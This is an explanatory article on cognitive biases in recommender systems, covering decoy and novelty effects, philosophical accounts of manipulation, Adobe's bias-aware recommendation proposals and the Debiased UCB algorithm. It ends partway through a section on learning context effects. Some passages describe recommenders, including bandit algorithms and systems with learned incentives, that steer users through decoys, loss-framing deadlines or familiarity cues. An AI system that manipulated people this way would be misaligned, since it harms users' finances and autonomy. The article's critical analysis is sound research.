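# Modelling cognitive biases in recommender systems: the decoy effect, novelty preference and the risk of manipulation

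## The decoy effect, novelty preference and what counts as manipulation

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what the user will click, watch or buy. Shops use recommenders for products, streaming services for films and songs, and social networks for posts. The user sees the items in a list, and people seldom judge an item on a list by itself. A hotel room at 150 euros seems expensive beside one at 90 and moderate beside one at 300. Psychologists class many such effects as cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational or consistent judgement. Some researchers have proposed that recommenders should model these biases explicitly, in a way that leaves both seller and buyer better off. But a company that can predict its customers' mistakes can also profit from them, often without the customers noticing.

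### How biased choices enter a recommender's data

A typical recommender works in a loop. It starts from a log of what users clicked, watched, bought or rated. A model uses the log to estimate a score for each pair of user and item, such as the probability that the user will buy the item. The software fills the result list with the highest-scoring candidates, in order. It then logs what the user picks, and engineers retrain the model on the enlarged log.

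A click is evidence that the user likes an item, but it also depends on the item's position and the items shown beside it. *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem* (Schedl, Lesota and colleagues, 2024) describes how users click more on items at the beginning of a list and, to a lesser degree, at the end, and how those clicks then shape the next version of the model. A contrast effect is any change in how people judge an item that comes from the items shown beside it. The paper describes one case, in which a decent item looks much less appealing next to an exceptional one.

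The feedback loop can move recommendations away from people's tastes without anyone intending it. Schedl and colleagues simulated twenty rounds of recommendation and retraining on the listening records of 11,776 people, adding one recommended song per user to the data each round. Swedish artists made up about 16% of Swedish listeners' actual listening, but only about 10% of their recommendations in the first round and under 9% in the last. For British listeners, the domestic share of recommendations moved slightly closer to their actual listening. No real person responded to the recommendations, so the simulation shows only how retraining can change a model when its own suggestions are added to its training data.

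### A decoy, worked through

Take three flights, with invented prices and durations.

| Flight | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 euros | 10 hours |
| B | 160 euros | 6 hours |
| D | 170 euros | 6.5 hours |

B is cheaper and faster than D, so nobody who cares only about money and time has a reason to choose D when B is available. This means B dominates D. A does not dominate D, because it costs 70 euros less but takes three and a half hours longer. B is called the target, A the competitor and D the decoy. The decoy effect occurs when adding D to the list makes people choose B more often. Psychologists also call it the attraction effect or the asymmetric dominance effect. Some writers on recommenders, including Schedl and colleagues, use "decoy" for showing a very expensive item first so that later ones seem cheap, but this is anchoring, which doesn't require a dominated option.

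The effect attracted attention because it breaks two rules that most theories of choice had built in. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the list:

P(A | A, B) / P(B | A, B) = P(A | A, B, D) / P(B | A, B, D)

Regularity is a weaker rule. It requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there:

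P(B | A, B) ≥ P(B | A, B, D)

Suppose 100 travellers see only A and B, and 60 of them choose A and the other 40 choose B. The table shows three possible results of adding D, again with invented numbers.

| Outcome | A | B | D | Odds of A to B | Independence | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before D | 60 | 40 | – | 1.5 | – | – |
| D takes from both in proportion | 54 | 36 | 10 | 1.5 | holds | holds |
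| D takes mostly from B | 58 | 32 | 10 | 1.8 | fails | holds |
| Decoy effect | 48 | 50 | 2 | 0.96 | fails | fails |

When D takes mostly from B, the result conflicts with the independence rule, but it is familiar to marketers because a new product usually draws its customers from the products it most resembles. When B gains ten buyers, both rules fail. Independence must fail in this case because it requires D to take the same fraction of buyers from A and from B, so neither could grow.

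An item's set-independent utility is its value to a user judged alone, and its set-dependent utility is its apparent value given the rest of the list. Suppose a recommender model uses only set-independent utility, gives A a value of 6 and B a value of 4, and predicts each item's share by dividing its value by the total. It predicts 60% for A and 40% for B, as observed. If D is added with any positive value v, B's predicted share becomes 4/(10 + v), which is always below 40%, so the model cannot predict the 50 buyers B gets. If the model is retrained on the list with D and A's value stays at 6, it can match the odds between A and B only by raising B's value to 6.25. It will then predict 51 buyers for B on the next list with A and B alone, when only 40 will choose it.

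### The first experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, tried to produce violations of regularity. Five years earlier, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce had called regularity the one general property of choice probabilities that no data had yet contradicted. They asked 153 business students to choose cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets, each from a set of two or three options with two attributes. A typical target was a beer that cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, and its competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. One of the target's decoys also cost $1.80 but had a rating of 40.

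Comparing matched groups of students, Huber and colleagues found that adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the gain was 16 points for television sets but 2 for lotteries. The decoys themselves drew about 2% of choices. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without decoys. The target's share was 53% without a decoy and 56% with one, a difference of only three points. The researchers attributed this smaller difference to students repeating the answers they remembered.

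The decoy's position also mattered. Decoys that were worse than the target only on its weak attribute, like the cheap beer with the rating of 40, added 13 points. Decoys that were worse only on the target's strong attribute added 4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Decoys that were worse on both added 8. Flight D is of this last kind, because it is worse than B on both price, B's weak attribute, and speed, its strong one. Huber and colleagues suspected that people find dominance harder to see when they have to check both attributes.

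These results came from students who compared two or three options on paper and bought nothing. The article predicted that dominance would matter less with more options and attributes, and it suggested planting decoys in mail-order catalogues as a test. Researchers still disagree about whether decoys affect what real customers buy.

### Two explanations

One explanation is that the decoy changes how much weight people give each attribute. Without D, the flight prices run from 100 to 160 euros, and A's saving of 60 euros covers the whole range. With D, the range runs to 170, and the same saving covers six sevenths of it, so it may feel smaller. D also adds a duration between 6 and 10 hours, which may make B's advantage in time feel larger. If this were the full explanation, a more extreme decoy should work better, but in the 1982 experiment doubling the distance between decoy and target left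 the gain at 13 points.

The other explanation is that the decoy supplies an easy reason to choose. A traveller who can't decide between cheap and fast has no good argument for either, but she can easily see that B beats D and give that as her reason. Simonson (1989) tested this explanation in *Choice Based on Reasons* by giving 372 marketing students choices that included beers and cars. In one, a $1.90 beer with a quality rating of 65 competed with a $2.80 beer rated 75. The cheaper beer took 31% when the two stood alone, 43% when a decoy favoured it and 19% when a decoy favoured its rival. Half of the students had to put their names on the questionnaire and were told that the class would evaluate their decisions. Across the beers and cars, switching the decoy from favouring the rival to favouring an option raised that option's share by about 17 points more in this group than among students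 who answered in confidence.

Simonson's results also show why reported effect sizes differ so much. For the same students and the same beers, the effect is 12 points when 43% is compared with 31%, which tests regularity, and 24 points when 43% is compared with 19%.

Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, tested the two explanations at a laboratory in Nottingham, where 207 people chose among gambles and then played one of their choices for real money. The decoy effect was small, averaging about 7 points on the more generous comparison, compared with about 24 in an earlier experiment with gambles. Castillo then doubled the range that the decoys added, which should have strengthened the effect if the weights explanation were right, but found no clear increase. Finally, he used decoys that kept the doubled range but were worse than both gambles. For these decoys, the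 weights explanation predicts the usual effect and the reasons explanation predicts none. He found no effect in some comparisons, but in others people moved away from the gamble that the decoy was supposed to help, which neither explanation predicts. About half of the participants chose consistently or almost consistently whichever decoy they saw, while 68 followed the pattern that the reasons explanation predicts. This evidence favours the reasons explanation over the weights explanation, but the reasons explanation doesn't account for all the results.

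A further condition narrows the group of people on whom a decoy can work. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) suggests that several studies failed to find the effect because their decoys were worse than both options rather than just one. If people combine both attributes into a single measure of value, they may judge the intended decoy worse than the competitor as well as the target, and then it favours neither option. In four experiments with shapes, the effect appeared reliably when people could easily see that the decoy was worse than the target and less easily see that it was worse than the competitor.

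In the flight example, a traveller who values an hour at 10 euros faces a total cost, counting money and time, of 200 euros for A, 220 for B and 235 for D. D is her worst option, and she would take A with or without it. A traveller who values an hour at 25 euros faces totals of 350 for A, 310 for B and 332.50 for D, and would take B with or without D. D can sway only people who have no settled value for an hour of their time, or who don't work out the total cost.

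### Novelty preference and satiation

A decoy changes an item's appeal through the items shown beside it, whereas novelty depends on what the user has seen before. Novelty preference is the tendency to favour what is new or not recently seen. Satiation is the temporary fall in enjoyment of an item or genre after repeated exposure. A listener might rate a jazz album eight out of ten on Monday, five after hearing it every evening until Thursday, and eight again two weeks later. A recommender that relies only on the listener's log will offer more jazz on Friday because the log is full of it, even though the listener's enjoyment has fallen.

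Satiation alone involves no mistake. His enjoyment really has fallen, and a list with something else on it serves him better. Wanting variety for its own sake can also be an ordinary preference, as with a diner who orders a different dish on each visit and is glad of it afterwards. It becomes a novelty bias when it leads people to choose what they would not endorse on reflection. A plausible case is someone who skips from one new clip to the next all evening and then says she would rather have watched the film she had saved, especially if this happens most evenings. One disappointing choice proves little, since trying unfamiliar things is risky and is also the only way to find out whether one likes them. The evidence has to come from a pattern of choices. Because the log records clicks from boredom, clicks from curiosity and clicks the user regrets in the same way, the evidence also has to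 include something other than clicks, such as what people plan in advance or say about the evening later.

Not everyone prefers novelty. When Schedl and colleagues surveyed users of music streaming services, 48 of the 88 who both made and played playlists said they played their own more often than other people's, and only 18 said the opposite. Schedl and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people value what they have put effort into. Whatever the cause, a recommender that assumed all listeners want unfamiliar music equally would serve many of these users badly.

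### Exploiting, correcting and using a bias

A designer whose recommender includes a model of a bias can use that model in three ways. Suppose the booking site earns a higher commission on B. The site can exploit the decoy effect by adding D to the list whenever a traveller hesitates between A and B. It can correct for the effect by removing D, or by keeping D and giving less weight at the next retraining to purchases of B made when D was listed. Or it can use the effect for the traveller's own aims. If she has told the site that she always picks the cheapest flight and arrives exhausted, D may help her do what she had already decided.

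A recommender can also exploit users' preference for novelty, correct for it, or use it to help them. A video service can fill the feed with unseen clips because they lengthen the session, or it can give less weight to clicks that users later regret. A language course can introduce a new kind of exercise when the learner's attention flags.

The site shows the same list of flights whether it exploits the bias or uses it to help the traveller. The two cases differ in who chose the target and whether anyone checked that the traveller benefited. A win-win design, one said to serve both the user and the seller or platform, therefore needs a stated measure of the user's benefit. The conversion rate, the share of users shown an item who buy it, is not such a measure, because it rises in both cases. Schedl and colleagues argue that cognitive biases are not only defects, and that some can do good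 when a recommender accounts for them. For example, they suggest placing songs by underrepresented artists in a collection with a popular track, whose appeal will make the songs around it more attractive. This would help the artists, but the popular track's appeal does not show whether listeners would also benefit.

### What counts as manipulation

Everyone agrees that some influence on a customer is harmless. A site that tells a traveller that B is four hours faster has influenced her and wronged nobody. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between persuasion, which works by giving reasons, and coercion, which works by removing acceptable alternatives, and they disagree about what marks it off. (European law has definitions of its own.)

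The most influential account of manipulation in digital systems treats secrecy as its defining feature. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. In their view, such influence can cost people money, but the deeper harm is to autonomy, the ability to decide for oneself. Their earlier paper, *Online Manipulation* (2018), called manipulation hidden influence at its core.

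On this account, flight D is manipulative if the site listed it to sell B and the traveller cannot readily tell why it is there, even though every price and duration is true. If D is just another airline's poor offer that the search returned as an ordinary result, it may lead just as many people to choose B, but nobody has manipulated them.

Critics have attacked both the link to autonomy and the link to secrecy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies to Susser and colleagues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test for a loss of autonomy. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that manipulation can be open. They give the guilt trip as the classic example, because the target often knows exactly what the other person is doing and it works anyway. A defender of the covert account can reply that something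 usually stays hidden, such as the calculation behind the hurt tone of voice. That is true of some guilt trips, but not of those that both sides recognise. Franklin and colleagues take the weaker position that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, since more of it will on average mean more manipulation, and that regulators should look out for cases where the proxy misleads.

For recommenders, how much disclosure can achieve depends on how this dispute is resolved. *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems* (Mondragón Briseño, 2024) simulated a book recommender that promoted certain titles. Readers' preferences shifted by 9.79% when the promotion was hidden and by 4.01% when they were aware of it, compared with 2.58% when there was no promotion. The readers were software agents, so these numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions about how awareness works. Still, they illustrate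 how disclosure could weaken an influence without removing it.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, objects that the covert account misses clear cases of manipulation. In his view, a manipulator chooses a method because it works and is indifferent to whether it shows the other person any good reason to act. This covers the open guilt trip. It also covers flight D, even with a label reading "shown for comparison", if the company picked D only because it sells more of B. A note saying that B costs 15 euros for each hour saved would have given the traveller a reason to consider, but adding D doesn't change B's price or duration. A genuine offer at 170 euros does tell her something about what fast flights cost, however, and a company that showed D for that reason would not be indifferent. Whether D is manipulative therefore depends largely on why the company included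 it, which the traveller cannot tell from the list.

Motives are harder still to establish when no person made the decision. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) uses incentive, intent, covertness and harm as its four criteria for manipulation. A system has an incentive when it can raise its reward by changing what people do. One way to look for an incentive is to diagram everything the system's decisions affect and check whether a path to the reward runs through the user's behaviour. Recommenders may, for instance, have an incentive to make users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. Intent, in a definition that Franklin and colleagues quote, requires that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition distinguishes intentional manipulation from manipulation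 that happens only by accident.

Intent is the criterion most open to dispute. A bandit algorithm, which tries options and gradually favours the successful ones, might discover that lists with D earn more commission, even though the algorithm contains no representation of a decoy. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that one can still attribute an intention to such a system, based on the aims of its designers or of the product, or on effects that the designers should have foreseen, much as in the law of negligence. It concedes that this becomes more complicated as systems act more independently of their designers.

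The four criteria give separate answers for flight D. There is an incentive if the site's software earns more when travellers buy B. Intent is clear if an employee added D to steer travellers to B, and arguable if a bandit algorithm selected it. Travellers can see D but aren't told why it is listed. Harm depends on how much a traveller values time. Switching from A to B means paying 60 euros more to save four hours, which is a net loss of 20 euros for someone who values an hour at 10 euros and a net gain of 40 for someone who values it at 25. But D is least likely to sway people who have a settled value for their time. Most of those who do switch had no such value, so it is hard to say whether switching left them worse off.

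## The Adobe proposal for bias-aware recommendation and the algorithm that followed

Researchers at Adobe have given the fullest account of the idea that recommenders could model their users' biases for the good of both sides. In *Personalizing with Human Cognitive Biases*, Theocharous, Healey and colleagues (2019) hypothesised that engineers could design a new generation of recommenders by explicitly modelling biases such as contrast, decoy, distinction and framing. Georgios Theocharous, the lead author, returned to the idea in a longer paper in 2020. In 2021 he and three others published an algorithm with a more cautious purpose than these proposals, which was to stop a recommender from exploiting contrast effects.

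### Three groups of biases

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) mostly covers systems that Adobe Research had worked on for recommending advertisements, software tutorials and editing tools. These systems use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward over time. In the last part of the paper, Theocharous and colleagues argue that future recommenders should also account for how people decide. Existing systems maximise averages such as the share of users who click, but people don't judge options by their expected value. They wrote that no academic was studying bias-aware recommenders and no company had one. Two years later, *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) still reported that AI systems generally made no use of human biases.

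The 2020 paper sorts the biases into three groups.

| Group | Biases | What they affect in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, risk and ambiguity | Loss aversion, risk aversion, ambiguity aversion | How a customer weighs the chance of regretting a purchase |
| Collective effects | Contrast effect, decoy effect, distinction bias, framing effect | How an item looks beside other items, or in a particular presentation |
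| Long-term decision making | Choice-supportive bias, anchoring or confirmation bias, hyperbolic discounting, decision fatigue, selective perception | How a customer chooses over many visits |

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Distinction bias makes two items seem more different when viewed side by side than when viewed separately. People with a choice-supportive bias remember their past purchases as better than they were, and hyperbolic discounting is a strong preference for whatever arrives soonest.

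In their list of biases, Theocharous and colleagues treat anchoring and confirmation bias as one bias but define only confirmation bias. They also include decision fatigue, though they concede that it isn't strictly a bias. A larger problem is that they give no test for when a pattern of choice is a mistake. They illustrate hyperbolic discounting with customers who prefer an item that ships sooner, but that preference isn't a mistake if the customer needs a present by Saturday.

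The same difficulty affects their remark about novelty. They write that even when a recommender has identified which genre of film or book a user likes, it may do better by offering something new, because of fatigue and novelty bias. They give no formula for either, though other researchers have since built models of satiation. They describe the expected gain as an "uplift in system results". If results are measured in clicks, the system records three successes when a reader opens three unfamiliar novels and abandons each after a chapter.

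### Loss aversion, fitted to each customer

The proposal is most specific about loss aversion. It relies on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and do not weigh probabilities in proportion to their size. Other researchers had already built prospect theory into reinforcement learning. Theocharous and colleagues want to go further and fit the theory's curve to each person, adjusting its steepness and turning point to the person's character, immediate situation and history with the system.

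A simplified example with invented numbers shows what such a curve would add. A customer is considering a pair of headphones. She has a 60% chance of liking them, which would leave her 100 euros better off after paying, and a 40% chance of regretting them, which would leave her 100 euros worse off. The expected value is a gain of 20 euros (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). If losses count double for her, the purchase feels like a loss of 20 euros (60 − 80), and she doesn't buy. For a customer whose losses count only 1.2 times as much as gains, it feels like a gain of 12 euros (60 − 48).

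A shop that knows losses count double for her could offer free returns. If a return is only 10 euros' worth of trouble, the purchase now feels like 60 − 8, or a gain of 52, and she can correct a mistake. But the shop could also tell her that she will lose a 20-euro discount at midnight. Walking away then feels like a loss of 40, while buying feels like a loss of only 20, so she buys, though the chance that she will like the headphones hasn't changed. Both tactics follow from the same fitted curve, and the proposal contains no rule for choosing between them.

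Fitting a curve to each person would also take a lot of data. Theocharous and colleagues suggest starting with theme parks, cruise ships and hotel chains with loyalty programmes, where the operator can record purchases, questions and facility use as well as clicks. A company with such records would also know which guests are most sensitive to losses.

### The win-win aim

Theocharous and colleagues want to use biases in a way that is "win-win for both the marketer and the consumer". They later write that the redesigned systems will be able to "exploit human deviations from perfect rationality". The word "exploit" need not imply manipulation, because in reinforcement learning it is a neutral term for using what a system has already learned. What the systems would maximise matters more than this choice of word.

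In the paper's general model, the reward is 1 when a user accepts a recommendation and 0 when she doesn't. The preferred measure of success is lifetime value, defined as clicks per visitor rather than clicks per visit. Suppose one strategy gets 10 clicks from 100 people who each visit once, and another gets 20 clicks from 100 people who each visit four times. The second has half as many clicks per visit but twice the lifetime value. This measure favours strategies that accept fewer clicks now to get more over time, and a defender of the proposal could argue that people wouldn't keep coming back to a shop that served them badly.

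That argument is reasonable when customers can see that something has gone wrong. It fails for influence they don't notice, because a customer who never learns why she preferred one item has no reason to stay away. People also return out of habit or for lack of an alternative. The paper's example of a good long-term strategy is a car maker's website that shows visitors an attractive finance offer and a servicing deal before the discount. In that example, the extra visits are steps towards a sale. Theocharous and colleagues expect bias-aware systems to match people with products that will make them happy, but they don't propose a way to measure that happiness.

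### The portfolio that friends hold

The best case for the proposal is an example about investing. A woman with a strong familiarity bias wants to buy only a stock she knows, so she is unlikely to keep a diversified portfolio. A recommender that models this bias could make the diversified portfolio seem more familiar, for example by mentioning friends who have similar ones.

One can state the benefit here without counting clicks. Suppose 25 stocks have independent returns, each with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 30%. Holding all 25 in equal amounts gives the same expected return as holding one, but a standard deviation of only 6%. Real stocks tend to fall together, so the actual reduction in risk is smaller, but most investors would still welcome it.

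The message itself is harder to defend. Her friends' holdings are some evidence, since friends may have similar incomes and plans and may have thought carefully about their savings. But she can't learn from their names what the portfolio contains, what it costs or why spreading money reduces risk. Her mistake was to treat familiarity as a sign of safety, and the platform relies on that mistake to sell her something better. The same message would work equally well for a fund with high fees, or for a speculative share that three of her friends happen to own. The platform could also mislead her by naming those three and leaving out the 37 friends who own nothing of the kind.

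Susser and colleagues would call the message manipulative if she could not easily discover that the platform chose it to exploit her weakness for the familiar. On Klenk's account, it depends on whether the designers cared if her friends' choices were a good reason for her to invest. The designers could have avoided the problem by showing her that she would lose half her savings if her one stock halved in price, while someone with 25 equal holdings would lose 2% if one of them did. They could also have asked her first. If she had said that she meant to diversify and kept putting it off, her friends' example might help her do what she had already decided. The paper's example includes neither this question nor a check on the portfolio the platform is selling.

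### Separating an item's appeal from the contrast effect

Nota, Theocharous and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Contrast Effect Exploitation in Recommendations*, are warier of how recommenders use biases. They compare a system trained only on clicks or sales to a shady used-car salesman who will use any trick that closes the deal. Their example is a trick that exploits the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose a middle option over the cheapest or most expensive one. A salesman who wants to sell a particular car can show it alongside a cheaper one and a more expensive one.

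In the online shop they describe, a separate program first picks a set of items to suit the customer. Their algorithm selects one item from this set to recommend. It then selects a contrast group, made up of that item and two similar ones, for the shop to display. The reward is 1 if the customer buys the recommended item and 0 otherwise.

Nota and colleagues split the conversion rate of item i in group g into two parts:

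r(i, g) = r(i) + b(i, g)

Here r(i) is the probability that a customer would buy the item if the shop showed it on its own, and b(i, g) is the amount the group adds to or subtracts from that probability. The split follows the distinction between set-independent and set-dependent utility, with purchase probabilities in place of utilities. The shop never observes r(i) directly because it always displays items in groups.

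To estimate r(i), the method replaces the contrast effect with something simpler. It computes a distance score d(g) for each group, a single number for how similar the three items are according to the catalogue, and assumes that the effect depends only on this number:

r(i, g) = r(i) + b(d(g))

All items share the same curve b. Nota and colleagues think a plausible curve peaks at some intermediate distance and is flat at both ends, because neighbours that are nearly identical to the item or nothing like it would have no effect. A linear regression then estimates one number for each item and a few weights that determine the curve's shape.

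For example, suppose the shop has displayed a kettle equally often in groups with distances of 0.2 and 0.5, and 3.0% and 4.0% of customers bought it, respectively. It has displayed a toaster only at 0.5, where 3.6% bought it. The toaster has the higher raw average, 3.6% against 3.5%, but only because of the items displayed with it. Moving from 0.2 to 0.5 added one percentage point to the kettle's rate, so only 2.6% would have bought the toaster at 0.2. The kettle is therefore ahead by 0.4 points at either distance.

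The regression can rank items in this way even if the shop doesn't know which distance, if any, produces no contrast effect. Adding half a point to both items' own appeal and subtracting half a point from the whole curve would leave every prediction unchanged, so, as Nota and colleagues point out, it would not affect the ranking. For the same reason, the shop cannot use the regression to work out how many sales the grouping caused unless it knows from another source where the curve is zero.

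A more serious limitation is that the distance score belongs to the group, so the method adds the same contrast effect whichever of the three items the shop is recommending. If flights A, B and D from the earlier example form a group, the model must give all three the same bonus. In the decoy effect, though, D helps B and hurts A. To represent this, a score would have to depend on which item dominates which, as some later decoy scores do. The method can at best capture contrast effects that depend on similarity alone.

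### Debiased UCB

A shop that always recommended the item with the best record so far would never find out about the others. Nota and colleagues start from UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm whose name stands for "upper confidence bound". It gives each item a score equal to its observed conversion rate plus a bonus for uncertainty, and recommends the item with the highest score:

score(i) = observed rate of i + C × √(2 ln N / nᵢ)

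N is the number of recommendations so far, nᵢ is how many of them were for item i, and C is a constant that sets how much the algorithm explores. If C is 0.1, an item that has sold in 3% of 10,000 displays gets a bonus of 0.004 and a score of 0.034. An item that has sold in 2.5% of 100 displays gets a bonus of 0.043 and a score of 0.068, so the algorithm tries it again. As displays accumulate, the bonuses shrink and the algorithm favours the item that sells more often.

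Debiased UCB replaces the observed rate with the regression's estimate of the item's own appeal, and the bonus with the margin of error around that estimate. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It recommends the item whose own appeal has the highest upper limit.
2. It selects a contrast group for that item, using ordinary UCB1.
3. It computes the group's distance, displays the group and records whether the customer bought the item.
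4. It updates the regression and slightly raises the confidence level, so that neglected items eventually get another turn.

The distance has to vary between groups, because otherwise the regression could not separate the curve from the items' own appeal.

The parameter β lets the shop choose how far to exploit contrast effects when selecting an item. The algorithm adds β times the UCB1 score to (1 − β) times the debiased score. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary UCB1, and β = 0 gives Debiased UCB.

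Suppose item X's own appeal is 0.030 and its best available group adds a contrast effect of 0.002, while item Y's own appeal is 0.025 and its best group adds 0.010. The contrast effects can differ even though all items share one curve, because the catalogue may contain no neighbours for X at the distance that sells best. Once the program has learned these numbers and the bonuses have faded, an item's score is its own appeal plus β times its best contrast effect.

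| Method | Score of X | Score of Y | Item picked | Sales per 1,000 displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 (β = 1) | 0.032 | 0.035 | Y | 35 |
| Mixed (β = 0.5) | 0.031 | 0.030 | X | 32 |
| Debiased UCB (β = 0) | 0.030 | 0.025 | X | 32 |

When the program shows Y instead of X, the shop loses 3 sales per 1,000 displays, or about 9% of its sales, but customers see the item that more of them would have bought without the contrast. The program switches from X to Y when β exceeds 0.625. Below that point, changing β has no effect on this pair, so raising it does not reduce exploitation gradually. The effect of β depends on how close the items in the catalogue are to one another.

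### The simulation

Nota and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated shop. They took products and reviews from a large Amazon dataset, grouped products that customers had viewed together, and used reviews and prices to calculate distance. The simulated customers' purchases depended on the review data plus a bell-shaped contrast curve. In each round, the simulator offered a random subset of items, and the program chose an item and a group. The researchers compared UCB1, Debiased UCB and the mixed version with β = 0.5, averaging the results over 10 trials.

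Regret measures how far a program's choice falls short of the best available one. Biased regret compares items' conversion rates within their groups, and so measures lost sales. Unbiased regret compares the items' own appeal. In the example of X and Y, UCB1 has a biased regret of 0 and an unbiased regret of 0.005, while Debiased UCB has a biased regret of 0.003 and an unbiased regret of 0.

In the simulation, UCB1 nearly minimized biased regret, but its unbiased regret stopped falling. Debiased UCB did best on unbiased regret and still reduced biased regret substantially, partly because some products sell badly in any group. The mixed version lost almost no sales compared with UCB1 and had lower unbiased regret, so Nota and colleagues concluded that it strictly improved on UCB1. They reported the results only as curves, without a table of values.

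The mixed version succeeded, but restraint can still reduce sales. With X and Y, the same setting of β = 0.5 loses the full 3 sales per 1,000. Whether a shop loses these sales depends on how often its most appealing items also have the most effective groups. The simulation also favoured the method, because its customers responded to distance along the kind of curve the method assumes, and the program had only to discover the curve's shape. No real customers took part. Nota and colleagues say that two of the most important tasks for later work are to check whether contrast effects exist in the shops concerned and to see how the algorithm handles realistic ones.

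### The grouping that sells hardest

Nota and colleagues want the algorithm to recommend the item that is most appealing on its own. Among the policies that do so, it should choose the one with the largest contrast effect. Debiased UCB does this by selecting groups with UCB1, which gradually settles on the group in which the item sells best.

The method therefore stops contrast effects from deciding which item the shop recommends, but they can still help sell it. If X had a group that added 0.010 instead of 0.002, Debiased UCB would find that group, and 40 in 1,000 customers would buy X. Ten of those 40 would not have bought it without the group. Nota and colleagues describe β = 0 as completely preventing the exploitation of contrast effects, but even at that setting these ten customers would be shown the most persuasive grouping in the catalogue.

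This would be easy to change. Nota and colleagues note that the choice of group does not affect an item's own appeal, so almost any way of choosing will work if it keeps trying every group. A shop could pick groups at random, or favour those with the smallest estimated effect. In the original example, giving up X's contrast effect entirely would lose the shop 2 more sales per 1,000. The researchers chose the more profitable option, perhaps because they were writing for an e-commerce audience. They warn shops that exploiting customers can drive them away and damage the seller's reputation in the long run.

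The item's own appeal, r(i), is also only a partial measure of the customer's benefit, because it is still a purchase rate from which the method has removed only one influence. If a misleading photograph or a false claim that only two are left makes people buy an item, the regression includes those purchases in r(i), since they occur in every group.

### Why choices alone cannot reveal a bias

In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and Naushan (2023) argue that algorithms that learn preferences from behaviour will get them wrong whenever psychological biases affect that behaviour. Debiased UCB addresses this by estimating the bias and subtracting it, but a shop cannot tell from choices alone which part of a choice is due to bias.

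Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only her behaviour π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so an observer who knew what she would do in every situation could still not work out what she wants from this alone.

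A traveller buys flight A when the list contains A and B, but buys B when the list also contains D. At least four explanations predict the same purchases on every list. The natural one is that she prefers A and is misled by D. She may instead be perfectly rational, and want A when D is absent and B when it is present. She may also want nothing and simply act this way, or want the opposite of everything she chooses and always fail to get it.

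Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd ones, because they are among the simplest. Saying that a person wants whatever she chooses takes almost no information beyond a record of her choices. A sensible account of human biases has to specify much more, such as why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Any account also has a mirror image, with the wants and the planner both reversed, that is about as simple as the original. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people plausibly want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply these. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree.

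Armstrong and Mindermann apply the argument to advertising. A system may show people manipulative advertisements and infer from their purchases that they like the products. They suggest one could detect such cases by checking whether a system has put someone in a situation where her behaviour serves her own reward function badly. But this check requires the reward function, which is what the observer was trying to find. It also has no natural starting point, since on their definition a system that merely fails to help someone become perfectly rational has also overridden her preferences.

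When Nota and colleagues call r(i) the unbiased conversion rate, they make the normative assumption that people want what they would buy without the contrast. This is plausible for a car that looks reasonably priced only because the salesman parked it next to a far more expensive one. It is less plausible when people need comparisons to judge a product. Few shoppers know whether a given brightness is high for a television, and a shopper who sees the television beside two others may choose better than one who sees it alone. In that case the contrast effect is partly information, and subtracting it makes the estimate of her preferences worse.

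Data could test the method's other assumptions. It assumes that a group adds the same number of percentage points to an item's purchase rate whether one customer in a thousand would buy the item or one in three. It also assumes one curve for all customers, on the grounds that contrast effects are universal. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 plan to fit biases to each person and with Castillo's finding that decoys leave many people's choices unchanged. With one shared curve, a shop would apply the same average correction to people who are easily swayed and people who aren't swayed at all.

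### Learning context effects from choice data

Other researchers have tried to learn context effects, the ways a list affects choices, without assuming their form in advance. Their models usually start from the logit, a standard model in economics in which the probability of choosing an item is proportional to the exponential of its utility. The plain logit obeys the independence rule that decoys violate, so the researchers let an item's utility depend on the list.

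Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, let the average features of the list change how much weight people give each feature:

utility of i on list C = (θ + A x̄) · xᵢ

Here xᵢ holds the item's features, such as its price and star rating, θ holds the usual weight of each feature, and x̄ is the average of the features over the list. Each number in the matrix A is the effect of one feature's average on one feature's weight. In an example they invented, a diner normally cares equally about fast service and a good wine list. On a list of cheap restaurants, the weight on speed doubles and the weight on wine falls to zero, and on a list of expensive ones the reverse happens.

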